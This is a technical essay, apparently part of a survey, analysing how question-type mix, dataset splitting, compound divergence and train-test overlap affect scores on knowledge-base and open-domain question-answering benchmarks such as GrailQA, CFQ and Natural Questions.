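If GrailQA++ had kept its questions but had GrailQA's mix of paths, RNG-KBQA would have scored about 87 instead of 53.6. The table shows the same calculation for the other two systems. Dutt and colleagues published the scores in the first two columns, and the other columns are calculated from their results by path.

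| System | GrailQA, zero-shot | GrailQA++ | GrailQA++ with GrailQA's mix | Fall due to the mix | Fall within paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNG-KBQA | 90.1 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 33.6 | 2.9 |
| ArcaneQA | 79.0 | 28.7 | 65.5 | 36.8 | 13.5 |
| BERT-Ranker | 77.4 | 22.2 | 80.0 | 57.8 | −2.6 |

The mix accounts for nearly all of RNG-KBQA's fall in score and about three quarters of ArcaneQA's. It accounts for slightly more than all of BERT-Ranker's, because BERT-Ranker did a little better on the new one-step and two-step questions than on the old ones. The mix also changes whether BERT-Ranker or ArcaneQA scores higher. With each system's accuracy on each path held fixed, BERT-Ranker leads by 80 to 66 under GrailQA's mix and trails by 22 to 29 under GrailQA++'s.

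The recalculated scores are imprecise because 78.5% of their weight rests on only 104 one-step questions in GrailQA++. RNG-KBQA's 87.2 has a margin of about ±5 points, so the remaining 2.9-point difference could be chance. ArcaneQA's 13.5-point difference is well outside its margin of about ±7, so the new questions were probably harder for it even when the path was the same.

We can also reverse the calculation by combining GrailQA's accuracies with GrailQA++'s shares. RNG-KBQA would then score about 42, assuming it gets nothing right on the path that GrailQA lacks. By this method, the mix lowers the score by 48 points and differences within paths raise it by 12. The two versions disagree because some of GrailQA's accuracies come from very few questions. For example, the accuracy of zero on GrailQA for "two entities, one and two steps" comes from about six questions, while the 73.3 on GrailQA++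 comes from 131. The version in the table is more reliable because it gives these small groups almost no weight.

### What GrailQA++ leaves out

Dutt and colleagues gave every system the correct entities, which removes entity-linking errors. They also excluded questions with counting, comparisons, dates or other literal values from both tests. These choices make it easier to isolate the effect of the path, but they raise the scores. BERT-Ranker's exact match on zero-shot questions is 77.4 in their experiment and 48.6 in Gu and colleagues' original one. One figure comes from the development set and the other from the test set, but the supplied entities and excluded questions probably explain most of the gap.

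Excluding one kind of question also changes the mix, and it affects some systems more than others. About 17% of GrailQA's questions use a function, such as counting or a superlative like "largest". Many of the superlative questions, such as which chemical element was discovered first, name no entity. Ranking systems start from an entity, so they do badly on these questions, while Transduction does better. Excluding them gives ranking systems an advantage.

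The annotators of GrailQA++ also named classes and relations explicitly and avoided paraphrases. Real questions are often vaguer, so GrailQA++ may still be too easy in this respect.

Paths can also make a question look harder than it is. On GrailQA++ questions with two entities, each one step from the answer, BERT-Ranker scored zero on exact match but 73.7 on F1. Its queries can use only one of the entities, so for a question about the powers that Catbus and Rocky the Flying Squirrel share, it could at best list all the powers of one of them. The high F1 suggests that the second entity often rules out few answers.

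Cattaneo and colleagues checked their Wikidata benchmark, GTSQA, for questions that name an entity not needed to find the answer. One question asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system can ignore the half about Geffen's child. About 26% of the training questions had an unneeded entity, and the team allowed no such questions in the test set.

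On this stricter test, the kind of novelty mattered as well as the number of steps. The comparison covered several systems that retrieve facts for a language model to reason over. SubgraphRAG, which scores all the facts around the entities at once, did best overall, with at least one correct answer on 78% of questions. RoG, which predicts paths of relations, managed 67%. SubgraphRAG did well on unseen relations, but RoG beat it on most of the unseen layouts. The overall gap between them therefore depends partly on how many questions have an unseen relation and how many have an unseen layout.

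### When the mix does not explain the difference

Khosla and colleagues tested systems trained on GrailQA on three other Freebase benchmarks, again with the correct entities supplied. On zero-shot questions with one entity and one step, RNG-KBQA's exact match was 87.1 on GrailQA, 41.8 on GraphQuestions and 31.4 on WebQuestionsSP. Differences in generalisation level or in the number of entities and steps can't explain this gap, because the comparison holds them constant.

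Khosla and colleagues' results by path can be used to estimate how much of each overall fall is due to the mix of questions. ComplexWebQuestions has no one-step questions, so the calculation has to weight GrailQA's accuracy on each path by that path's share of each benchmark. Khosla and colleagues did not report the forecasts this produces. RNG-KBQA scored 83.5 on GrailQA's zero-shot questions in this experiment.

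| Benchmark (zero-shot questions) | Forecast from the mix alone | Actual score | Fall explained by the mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphQuestions | 72 | 44.4 | 12 of 39 points |
| WebQuestionsSP | 66 | 22.6 | 17 of 61 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 30 | 18.4 | 53 of 65 |

Khosla and colleagues conclude that the structure of the questions does not explain the drop on other datasets. The figures for GraphQuestions and WebQuestionsSP support this. ComplexWebQuestions looks like an exception. In 45% of its zero-shot questions, the path starts from two entities, one and two steps from the answer, and RNG-KBQA got only about one in 18 of these right on GrailQA. But that result comes from a very small sample. If we instead use the score of 73.3 from GrailQA++ for this path, the forecast rises to about 60, and the mix explains only 23 points of the 65-point drop. We therefore can't tell from the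 published results how much the mix matters for ComplexWebQuestions.

Khosla and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to wording. GrailQA's zero-shot questions average 11.4 words and 4.7 common nouns, whereas those in WebQuestionsSP, which come from Google's search suggestions, average 6.7 words and 2.2 common nouns. GrailQA's questions often mention the class of an entity in the middle of the path, as in "what ship designer designed a ship that is designed by pete melvin?" A system can learn to rely on such hints and then fail when a searcher leaves them out. The other benchmarks generally had no more unfamiliar schema items per question than GrailQA, though.

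This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Khosla and colleagues compared the average wording of whole datasets, which also differ in their topics and annotation rules. A direct test would keep the queries fixed and change only the wording.

The same formula would apply if we treated wording as another way to divide questions into types. But each new division multiplies the number of types, so nobody can balance a test in every respect that matters. Three levels, seven paths and three styles of wording already make 63 combinations, and a test of 1,000 questions would have about 16 for each.

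### Which mix is the right one?

If a developer knows what users will ask, the share of each question type should match their questions. Neither GrailQA's mix nor the nearly equal shares in GrailQA++ are based on data about what users ask. GrailQA gives a lot of weight to unfamiliar questions, and GrailQA++ gives three-step questions more weight than one-step questions, although users probably ask three-step questions less often.

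The score of 90.1 is therefore as real a measure of RNG-KBQA's zero-shot accuracy as 53.6. The available evidence suggests that search queries are closer to GrailQA's mix. Cattaneo and colleagues report that only 34.5% of the test questions in WebQuestionsSP need more than one step, and none need more than two. For people who ask similar questions, a failure on three-step paths may rarely matter. But search engines have long been bad at complicated questions, and people may have learned not to ask them. They might ask many more if they had a system that could answer them.

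The right mix of i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot questions also changes over time, even if users keep asking the same questions, because adding training data can turn some zero-shot questions into compositional or i.i.d. ones.

When the mix is unknown, results for each question type are more useful than an average, since readers can apply their own weights. Gu and colleagues' Ranking system with BERT beats Transduction with BERT at all three levels, on both exact match and F1, so it would score higher under any mix of those levels. RNG-KBQA beats ArcaneQA on five of the seven paths in GrailQA++, ties on one and loses only on three-step questions. In a test with only one-step and three-step questions, ArcaneQA would score higher overall if more than about two thirds needed three steps. A developer who is confident that the share of three-step questions will be lower than that can choose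 RNG-KBQA without knowing the exact mix.

Research on language models suggests that ordinary differences in subject matter have a smaller effect than the difference between GrailQA and GrailQA++. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled questions from dozens of benchmarks, labelled them by subject and skill, and repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and with the subject mixes of two popular evaluations. Across 15 models, a model's average accuracy varied between the four methods by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. The overall ranking stayed broadly similar, but 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

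*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reweighted questions according to how similarly models performed on them. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. The effect of changing the mix depends on how much accuracy differs between question types. RNG-KBQA's accuracy ranges from zero to 97% across types.

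The mix can also affect which model someone chooses. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* put together a test for an English legal chatbot, using questions that combine legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters came first on this test, and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion came second. Their order was reversed on a general test balanced by subject.

Reweighting only works if the test has enough questions of each type. With independent questions, the standard error of a weighted score is

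SE = √(Σ w_k² a_k(1 − a_k)/n_k),

where n_k is the number of questions of type k. A type with few questions and a large weight dominates the error. Suppose a developer expects half of users' questions to be zero-shot and wants to reweight LC-QuAD 1.0 accordingly. At 50% accuracy, its seven zero-shot questions alone would give the new score a margin of about ±19 points.

GrailQA++ measures accuracy on each path much more precisely, to within about ±10 points at worst, because every path has at least 104 questions. Giving the paths nearly equal shares of the questions is an efficient way to measure accuracy on all of them when nobody knows which will matter most, even if those shares are an unrealistic forecast of what users will ask.

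## Can existing benchmarks be repaired by dividing them differently?

A benchmark whose test questions are mostly familiar may still contain enough variety for a harder test. Researchers can pool its questions and divide them by another rule, which takes far less work than writing new ones. Jiang and Usbeck tried this with LC-QuAD 1.0, LC-QuAD 2.0 and QALD-9. Their new test sets contain more unfamiliar questions, although the one for QALD-9 has fewer compositional questions than before. However, it is hard to learn much about generalisation from the scores they report.

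### Moving unfamiliar questions into the test set

The procedure puts all questions whose queries have the same set of schema items into one group. It then builds the test set in four steps:

1. Draw some groups at random and compare their questions with the rest of the pool. Questions with a schema item that the rest of the pool lacks are zero-shot and go into the test set. The others return to the pool.
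2. Draw groups again. Questions whose schema items all occur in the rest of the pool, but never as the same set, are compositional and go into the test set. The others return to the pool.
3. Draw single questions at random from the pool as i.i.d. questions. Whatever remains is the training set.
4. Label every test question again, because step 3 may have removed the last training question with a certain relation.

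Suppose the relation "currency" occurs in two groups, {currency} and {currency, capital}. If step 1 draws only the first group, that group's questions return to the pool, because the second group still contains "currency". "Currency" becomes unfamiliar only if step 1 draws both groups. This is less likely for relations that occur in many groups, so zero-shot questions will mostly involve rare relations.

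The user chooses how much to draw at each step. For QALD-9, Jiang and Usbeck deliberately raised the zero-shot share out of proportion.

| Dataset | New i.i.d. share | New compositional share | New zero-shot share | Old zero-shot share | Training questions, old / new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 | 21.0% | 64.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 4,000 / 3,420 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 40.5% | 32.7% | 26.8% | 7.8% | 24,177 / 20,321 |
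| QALD-9 | 8.1% | 23.7% | 68.2% | 34.0% | 408 / 385 |

The shares for the two LC-QuAD datasets cover the validation and test questions together. For LC-QuAD 1.0, the three levels total 1,580 questions (521 validation and 1,059 test). For LC-QuAD 2.0 they total 9,900, which matches the validation and test sizes only if the paper's table of sizes swaps the old and new splits. The training sizes above correct for this.

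### What happened to the scores

Jiang and Usbeck ran BART, HGNet and the template-based TeBaQA on the old and new splits. The table gives F1 before and after re-splitting.

| System and dataset | Overall | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HGNet, LC-QuAD 1.0 | 52.1 → 49.5 | 58.4 → 50.0 | 47.2 → 49.4 | 40.0 → 49.2 |
| BART, LC-QuAD 1.0 | 22.4 → 26.6 | 28.5 → 30.8 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 14.3 → 26.2 |
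| TeBaQA, LC-QuAD 1.0 | 2.5 → 0 | 4.1 → 0 | 1.4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| TeBaQA, QALD-9 | 12.1 → 10.0 | 20.2 → 18.2 | 5.8 → 5.0 | 11.3 → 10.7 |
| BART, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 4.1 → 2.9 | 4.6 → 4.4 | 3.7 → 2.8 | 0.6 → 0.8 |

They conclude that the systems do not generalise well on the new versions of QALD-9 and LC-QuAD 2.0, and that performance can rise on a newly balanced dataset such as LC-QuAD 1.0. Since a lower score counts as evidence that the new split is more demanding, and a higher one as a benefit of better balance, it is hard to see which result would have counted against the method.

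The experiment changes the test questions, the mix of levels and the training data all at once. The weighted average from the previous section can separate out some of the effect of the mix. Weighting BART's new scores at each level on LC-QuAD 2.0 by the old mix gives an overall F1 of 3.9, so the change in mix accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.2 points that BART lost. BART also gets about 96% of the questions wrong on either split, so its scores are a poor basis for comparing them.

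TeBaQA's fall on QALD-9 could easily be chance. Its first answer was right on 21 of 150 questions before the redivision and 17 of 173 afterwards. That is a fall of about four points, and the margin of error with so few questions is about seven. HGNet's fall of 2.7 points on LC-QuAD 1.0 is also within the margin of error for two tests of about 1,000 questions each.

BART's results on LC-QuAD 1.0 went the other way. If its score at each level had stayed the same, the new mix of questions would have lowered its overall F1 to about 19.5, but it rose to 26.6. This rise is just large enough to be significant if the questions are independent, but questions that share templates are not. The new split does give a much better estimate of BART's zero-shot accuracy, which previously rested on one correct answer out of seven. The new percentages fit a test set with 222 i.i.d., 684 compositional and 153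 zero-shot questions, of which BART got 70, 173 and 40 right. This suggests that BART does about as well on zero-shot questions as on compositional ones.

HGNet scores almost the same at all three levels after re-splitting. It may handle unfamiliar relations as well as familiar ones, or the levels may not capture what makes LC-QuAD questions hard for it. HGNet starts by outlining the shape of the query, and LC-QuAD 1.0 has only a few dozen shapes, so the new split hardly tests that step.

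TeBaQA's zero needs a different explanation, because the system also got none of the i.i.d. questions right. Jiang and Usbeck attribute the drop to leakage in the original split, where templates had carried features of the test questions into the training data. But TeBaQA had answered only 27 of the original 1,000 questions correctly, so leakage can't have helped it much. The exact set of schema items in each new i.i.d. question also still appears in the training data. If TeBaQA's accuracy on i.i.d. questions had stayed at 4%, it would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of getting all 222 wrong. A technical fault seems more likely than a failure to generalise. The researchers ran TeBaQA through the default query interface of a local installation, and a fault there or in retraining could have produced zeros everywhere.

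### What re-splitting cannot add

The new splits do not remove leakage either, although Jiang and Usbeck write that they do. Because LC-QuAD's templates have blanks for relations, the procedure can divide questions from the same template between the training and test data. A split by template would avoid this, but it could not test query shapes that the dataset lacks.

The same limit applies to relations. A relation can only be made unfamiliar by removing it from the training data, and dividing the dataset differently adds no new ones. This is a particular problem for a dataset as small as QALD-9, whose new test set has just 14 i.i.d. questions, too few for a useful comparison with the other levels.

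A better experiment would keep the test questions fixed and train the same system twice. One training set would include questions with the same combinations of schema items as the test questions, and the other would replace those questions with an equal number that lack these combinations. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the system gained from having seen the combinations, since the difficulty and mix of the test questions would be the same both times and could not account for it.

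### Measuring how new the combinations are

The labels i.i.d. and compositional also don't show how much of a query is new. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced the yes-or-no label with a measure of how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ. They developed this measure together with the generated dataset CFQ.

The building blocks of a question are called atoms, and their combinations are called compounds. Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" contain the same verbs, names and question forms, but combine them differently. A good test of recombination should keep the atoms about equally frequent in the training and test sets and make the compounds as different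 as possible.

In CFQ, the atoms are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries. Some rules build English phrases, and others turn their meaning into SPARQL. The generator records which rules it applied and how they depend on one another, and the compounds are parts of this record. A compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one gets little weight, to avoid counting the same thing twice.

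Let p_k be the weighted share of compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. Then

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p_k^0.1 q_k^0.9.

Atom divergence is calculated the same way, but uses the shares of atoms instead of compounds and sets both exponents to 0.5. Both measures are 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Because the exponents are uneven, compound divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs. Suppose a test set contains 10% of compound A and 90% of compound B. If the training set has the reverse, 90% of A and 10% of B, the compound divergence is 0.15. If B is missing from the training set, the divergence is 0.87. With exponents of 0.5, the values would be 0.40 and 0.68, so frequency would matter more. Exponents of 0.5 therefore suit atoms, since each atom should be equally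 common in both sets.

To build a split, the algorithm starts with an empty training set and an empty test set. It adds questions one at a time, each time choosing one that brings the two divergences close to their targets. It can also remove questions it added earlier. Keysers and colleagues used it to make three splits with maximum compound divergence, about 0.7, and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Each split has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. This leaves about half of CFQ unused, which gives the algorithm more ways to separate the compounds.

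Withholding whole query patterns, as in a query split, raises the compound divergence of CFQ only from 0 to 0.008, because a new pattern can consist almost entirely of smaller combinations that occur in the training data. Putting the longer queries in the test set raises it to 0.18.

### A large fall in accuracy

Keysers and colleagues trained three neural networks on both kinds of split: an LSTM, which is an older design that reads a sentence word by word, and two versions of the Transformer. They replaced the entities with placeholders so the networks didn't have to recognise names. Each score is the percentage of a network's queries that are identical to the reference.

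| Network | Random split | Maximum-divergence splits, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 |

A shortage of training examples cannot be the whole explanation, because all three networks still exceeded 95% on a random split with a tenth of the data. Many of their errors on the harder splits were omissions. For example, the best network left out the condition that the producer is female when given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a person.

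The researchers also made splits with intermediate divergences. Across the splits, compound divergence explained most of the variation in average accuracy, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.88 depending on the network. The ratio of question or query lengths explained much less, with an R² of 0.11 to 0.22. Length is still a factor in the maximum-divergence splits, whose training queries are 16% to 27% shorter on average than their test queries.

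Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, generated up to 41 times as many questions from similar rules. More training data helped, but it did not close the gap. With nearly 900,000 training questions, a Transformer still made about ten times as many errors at a divergence of 0.2 as on a random split. Errors on the random split had stopped falling by then, while errors at higher divergences were still falling. The researchers kept the network size and number of training steps fixed, so a larger network might have gained more from the extra data.

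This degree of control depends on CFQ being artificial. Keysers and colleagues found ComplexWebQuestions unsuitable because its questions lack a consistent record of how their parts fit together. A benchmark generated from rules can still have many templates. With entities and relations removed, CFQ has 34,921 query patterns, compared with 2,474 in ComplexWebQuestions. However, CFQ's language is unnatural and contains very little ambiguity. For example, one question asks whether a screenwriter's parent executive produced, edited, directed and wrote five different films.

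Real questions also pose a problem that CFQ largely avoids. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) points out that even a familiar idea may need an unfamiliar query fragment. The knowledge base may store the idea under a new relation or spread it over several facts. In Gu and colleagues' terms, such a question can test zero-shot generalisation as well as recombination.

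### What divergence does not explain

Compound divergence does not fully capture how hard a split is, because splits with the same divergence are not equally hard. The Universal Transformer averages 18.9% across the three maximum-divergence splits, but it scores 37.4% on one and 8.1% and 11.3% on the other two.

Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*, tested a dependency parser on the same questions. Its task is simpler because it only identifies grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. On a random split, it analysed the main words of 99.9% of the questions without error. On the three hardest splits, the figures were 96.6%, 71.4% and 56.8%, listed in the same order as the Universal Transformer's scores above. The parser scored lowest on the third split, whereas the Universal Transformer scored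 lowest on the second.

Fewer than seven grammatical constructions seemed to account for most of the difficulty in these splits, but a single divergence score can't be used to tell which ones. Goodwin and colleagues contrast CFQ with tests that hold out a named structure, where a researcher knows which ability has failed. The parser's smaller losses also suggest that writing SPARQL adds to the difficulty of recombining grammar.

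The connection between divergence and accuracy can even reverse. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) used SCAN, a much simpler artificial dataset in which systems translate commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions. They added new verbs and sentence structures to the training data, keeping the test set fixed and the size of the training set roughly constant. Compound divergence rose, but so did accuracy on the held-out structures, from 0–3% to 60–90%.

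Both results make sense because the studies increased divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues removed the test combinations from the training data, which makes the test harder. Moisio and colleagues added combinations that the test set lacks, which gives the system more varied examples to learn from. The formula measures only how far apart the two distributions are, so it is a better guide to difficulty when researchers divide one fixed pool of questions than when they compare training sets with different contents.

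The same researchers separated the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of size on COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical forms. The training sentences had phrases like "a cat on a mat" only as objects, and the test sentences had them as subjects. A Transformer got 2.1% of the test sentences right. With 60% more training sentences of the same kind, it got 1.7%, but adding other kinds of noun phrase, along with plurals and new tenses, raised its accuracy to 73.3%. With two further artificial noun phrases, it reached 92.4%. This suggests that new templates would improve a benchmark's training data more than new entities would, if the benchmark has thousands of questions from a few dozen templates.

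### How later systems have done on CFQ

CFQ's three hardest splits are now close to solved. The table gives exact-match scores on each. The results for T5-3B through Codex come from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Llama come from Fu and Liu's *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

| System | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Average |
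| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Transformer | 37.4 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 18.9 |
| T5-3B | 65.0 | 41.0 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| T5-3B with a simplified query format | 88.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| LeAR, which learns the grammatical structure of questions | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Codex, prompted step by step | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.0 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 81.1 |
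| Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 92.1 | 76.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

Pre-training on large amounts of text helped, but *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) found that on CFQ it helped only with lengths already seen in training. Changing the query format raised T5-3B's score by another 34 points. Ordinary SPARQL needs a separate triple for each combination of action and film, so a question about who directed and produced two films needs four triples. A more compact format stays closer to the wording of the question. Much of T5-3B's original failure therefore came from the output format, as the dependency parser's results had suggested.

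Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, reached 95% without fine-tuning. The researchers prompted it to break each question into grammatical parts and then answer a series of increasingly complex questions built from them. For each test question, they also selected 4 to 35 relevant examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions. On a sample of 500 test questions, the step-by-step method got 94.4% right, compared with 80.8% for a prompt with plain examples.

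CFQ was already public, so Codex may have seen some test questions during pre-training. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* argues against memorisation because plain prompts did worse, but their score of 80.8% is still high. A better argument is that the method also had to translate intermediate questions that do not appear in the dataset. Even if no test questions leaked, the splits control only which combinations occur in CFQ's training set, not which occur in a language model's pre-training data.

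A newer model does not automatically remove the gap between splits. With fine-tuning alone, Llama's scores on the first and second splits still differed by 16 points. Fu and Liu then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated eight candidate queries per question and those that did better than the others were rewarded. This added 2.8 points on average for Llama and 2.1 for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. When the fine-tuned models failed on a new combination, they often produced a familiar structure instead, much as the copying network did in the text-to-SQL experiments of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues.

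### The same method on human-written questions

CFQ's method needs a record of how each question was generated, which human-written questions lack. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) partly solved this in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* by using only the queries. In GeoQuery's query language, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps questions between the training and test sets until every atom in the test set also occurs in training. It then keeps swapping as long as this increases the compound divergence.

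This can repair an existing benchmark that has reference queries. Researchers could apply it to LC-QuAD or QALD-9, but it would not add missing relations there either, and it leaves differences in wording uncontrolled.

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) used these splits of GeoQuery and Spider along with others. The table gives the average exact match of six kinds of model, from LSTMs to T5.

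| Split | GeoQuery | Spider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 82.6 | 42.3 |
| New templates | 63.5 | 11.8 |
| Maximum compound divergence | 41.7 | 17.0 |
| Longer queries | 25.8 | 16.8 |

The three alternative splits are all much harder than a random one, but their order of difficulty depends on the dataset. Testing on new templates is the easiest of the three on GeoQuery and the hardest on Spider. The splitting method alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard the resulting test will be.

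### Do the benchmarks agree on which systems are better?

A benchmark for compositional generalisation could be useful even if its difficulty were arbitrary, as long as it ranked systems in the same order as other benchmarks for the same ability. Sun and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree on rankings, using 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. They included SCAN's maximum-divergence splits, but not CFQ.

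They compared rankings with Kendall's τ. Six kinds of model form 15 pairs, and for each pair, two splits either agree or disagree about which model is better:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs.

The average rank correlation between different splits was 0.22. If there are no ties, this means that two splits order about 61% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random rankings. Retraining the same models from different random starting points and testing them on the same split gave an average of 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Random variation in training therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between splits. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement.

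The origin of the data mattered more than the definition of compositionality. The average τ was 0.54 among splits of the two human-written datasets, 0.22 among splits of the artificial datasets, and 0.19 between the two groups. Different splitting methods applied to the same dataset agreed slightly better (0.38) than the same method applied to different datasets (0.32). When all four datasets were split by length, the average was only 0.16. Shaw and colleagues had also found that success on SCAN poorly predicted success on human-written questions.

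With only six models, the τ for any one pair of splits is very imprecise. For two unrelated rankings, its standard deviation would be about 0.35. The averages are more reliable, but they depend on the models chosen, and several of these scored close to zero on SCAN's hardest splits. However, the researchers checked whether very low or very high scores explained the poor agreement and found almost no connection.

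Random splits did better in this comparison than one might expect, appearing in five of the ten pairs with high agreement. For example, the ranking on GeoQuery's random split closely matches the rankings on Spider's splits by template and by compound divergence (τ = 0.84 and 0.83). A random split can greatly overstate how well systems handle new combinations and still rank them in a similar order. The order can also change, as it did for BERT and GloVe on GrailQA.

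No one seems to have directly repeated this study with CFQ or current language models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* comes closest, but it varied the subjects in the test set, not the relationship between training and test questions.

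## Does the same problem arise when the answers are found in text?

Templates explain much of the repetition in the benchmarks above, but large collections of questions that people wrote themselves also contain it. Several such collections are used in open-domain question answering, where a system receives a factual question without an accompanying passage and returns a short answer without first producing a logical form. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular datasets and found heavy repetition in all of them.

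| Dataset | Source of questions | Training questions | Test questions | Test questions repeated from training | Test answers that also occur in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 79,168 | 3,610 | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | trivia websites | 78,785 | 11,313 | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 3,778 | 2,032 | 27.5% | 57.9% |

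The questions in all three datasets were originally split at random. None of the test sets contains a word-for-word copy of a training question, so a simple search for duplicates would have found nothing.

### How the researchers counted repetition

To count repeated answers, a program checked whether each test answer also occurs in the training set, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. TriviaQA has the highest share of repeated answers, partly because it accepts almost 14 variants of each answer on average, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions.

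Identifying repeated questions requires human judgement. Lewis and colleagues drew 1,000 test questions at random from each dataset. For each question, a program listed up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer, and expert annotators looked for a paraphrase among them. When two annotators labelled the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93.

Most of the repeats are obvious. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and five required more. In one of the hardest pairs, the test question is about the island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and the training question describes it as an island that shares its name with a folk-rock band.

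The annotators sometimes matched questions loosely. In WebQuestions, for example, they matched "where was bin laden found and killed?" with a training question that asks for the country. A stricter definition of a match would lower the shares somewhat, but it would hardly affect the many pairs that differ by a word or two.

A larger dataset from the same source would not solve the problem. People search for the same things, and repeated test questions in Natural Questions have an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training set. If researchers collected twice as many searches and split them in the same proportions, each test question would have twice as many training questions that might match it, so the share of repeats would probably rise.

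### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues divided the test questions into three groups. To answer a question repeated from the training set, a system only has to recognise it and recall the answer. For a new question with a familiar answer, it could in principle choose from a list of all the training answers. For a new question with a new answer, it needs information from outside the training questions and answers.

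The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions for systems from 2019 and 2020. Open-book systems search Wikipedia for passages and take the answer from them. Closed-book systems are language models that answer from memory after training on question-answer pairs.

| System | Overall | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
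| Fusion-in-Decoder (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (open-book) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying by similarity of meaning | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Copying by shared words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The overall score is an average weighted by the sizes of the three groups (about 33%, 31% and 36%), so we can calculate how much each group contributes to it. Repeated questions account for about 46% of the correct answers from Fusion-in-Decoder, the best system at the time, and about 86% of those from BART. Without these questions, Fusion-in-Decoder would score about 41 and BART about 5.

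The repeated questions also make progress look smaller. Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 passages at once, beats DPR by 10 points overall. It leads by 14 and 15 points on the two groups of new questions, but by only two points on repeated questions, which is well within the margin of error for a group of about 325 questions. Its overall lead would have been about 50% larger on a test without repeats.

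The systems in the last two rows of the table find the training question most similar to the test question and copy its answer. The better one measures similarity using the part of DPR that turns a question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It can't give an answer that is absent from the training set, yet it scores within about seven questions of BART on the 3,610 in Natural Questions. It beats BART by 28.9 to 26.7 on TriviaQA and trails it by one point on WebQuestions. Like the template baseline in text-to-SQL, it shows how high a system can score just by repeating what is in the training set.

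Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the same idea to eleven datasets for classifying text and finding answers in a given passage. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, copying the label of the most similar training article gave 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for a fine-tuned model. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles that crowd workers wrote under tight constraints, copying was barely better than guessing. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that naturally collected data overlap more than synthetic or deliberately difficult data. But copying measures overlap more crudely in classification, because two articles about different football matches share a label without repeating each other.

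### Are the new questions harder anyway?

The groups differ in how common their answers are, as well as in their relation to the training set. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, numbers and public figures, will rarely be in the group with new answers. A system that struggles with obscure people and places would therefore do badly on this group even if it had memorised nothing.

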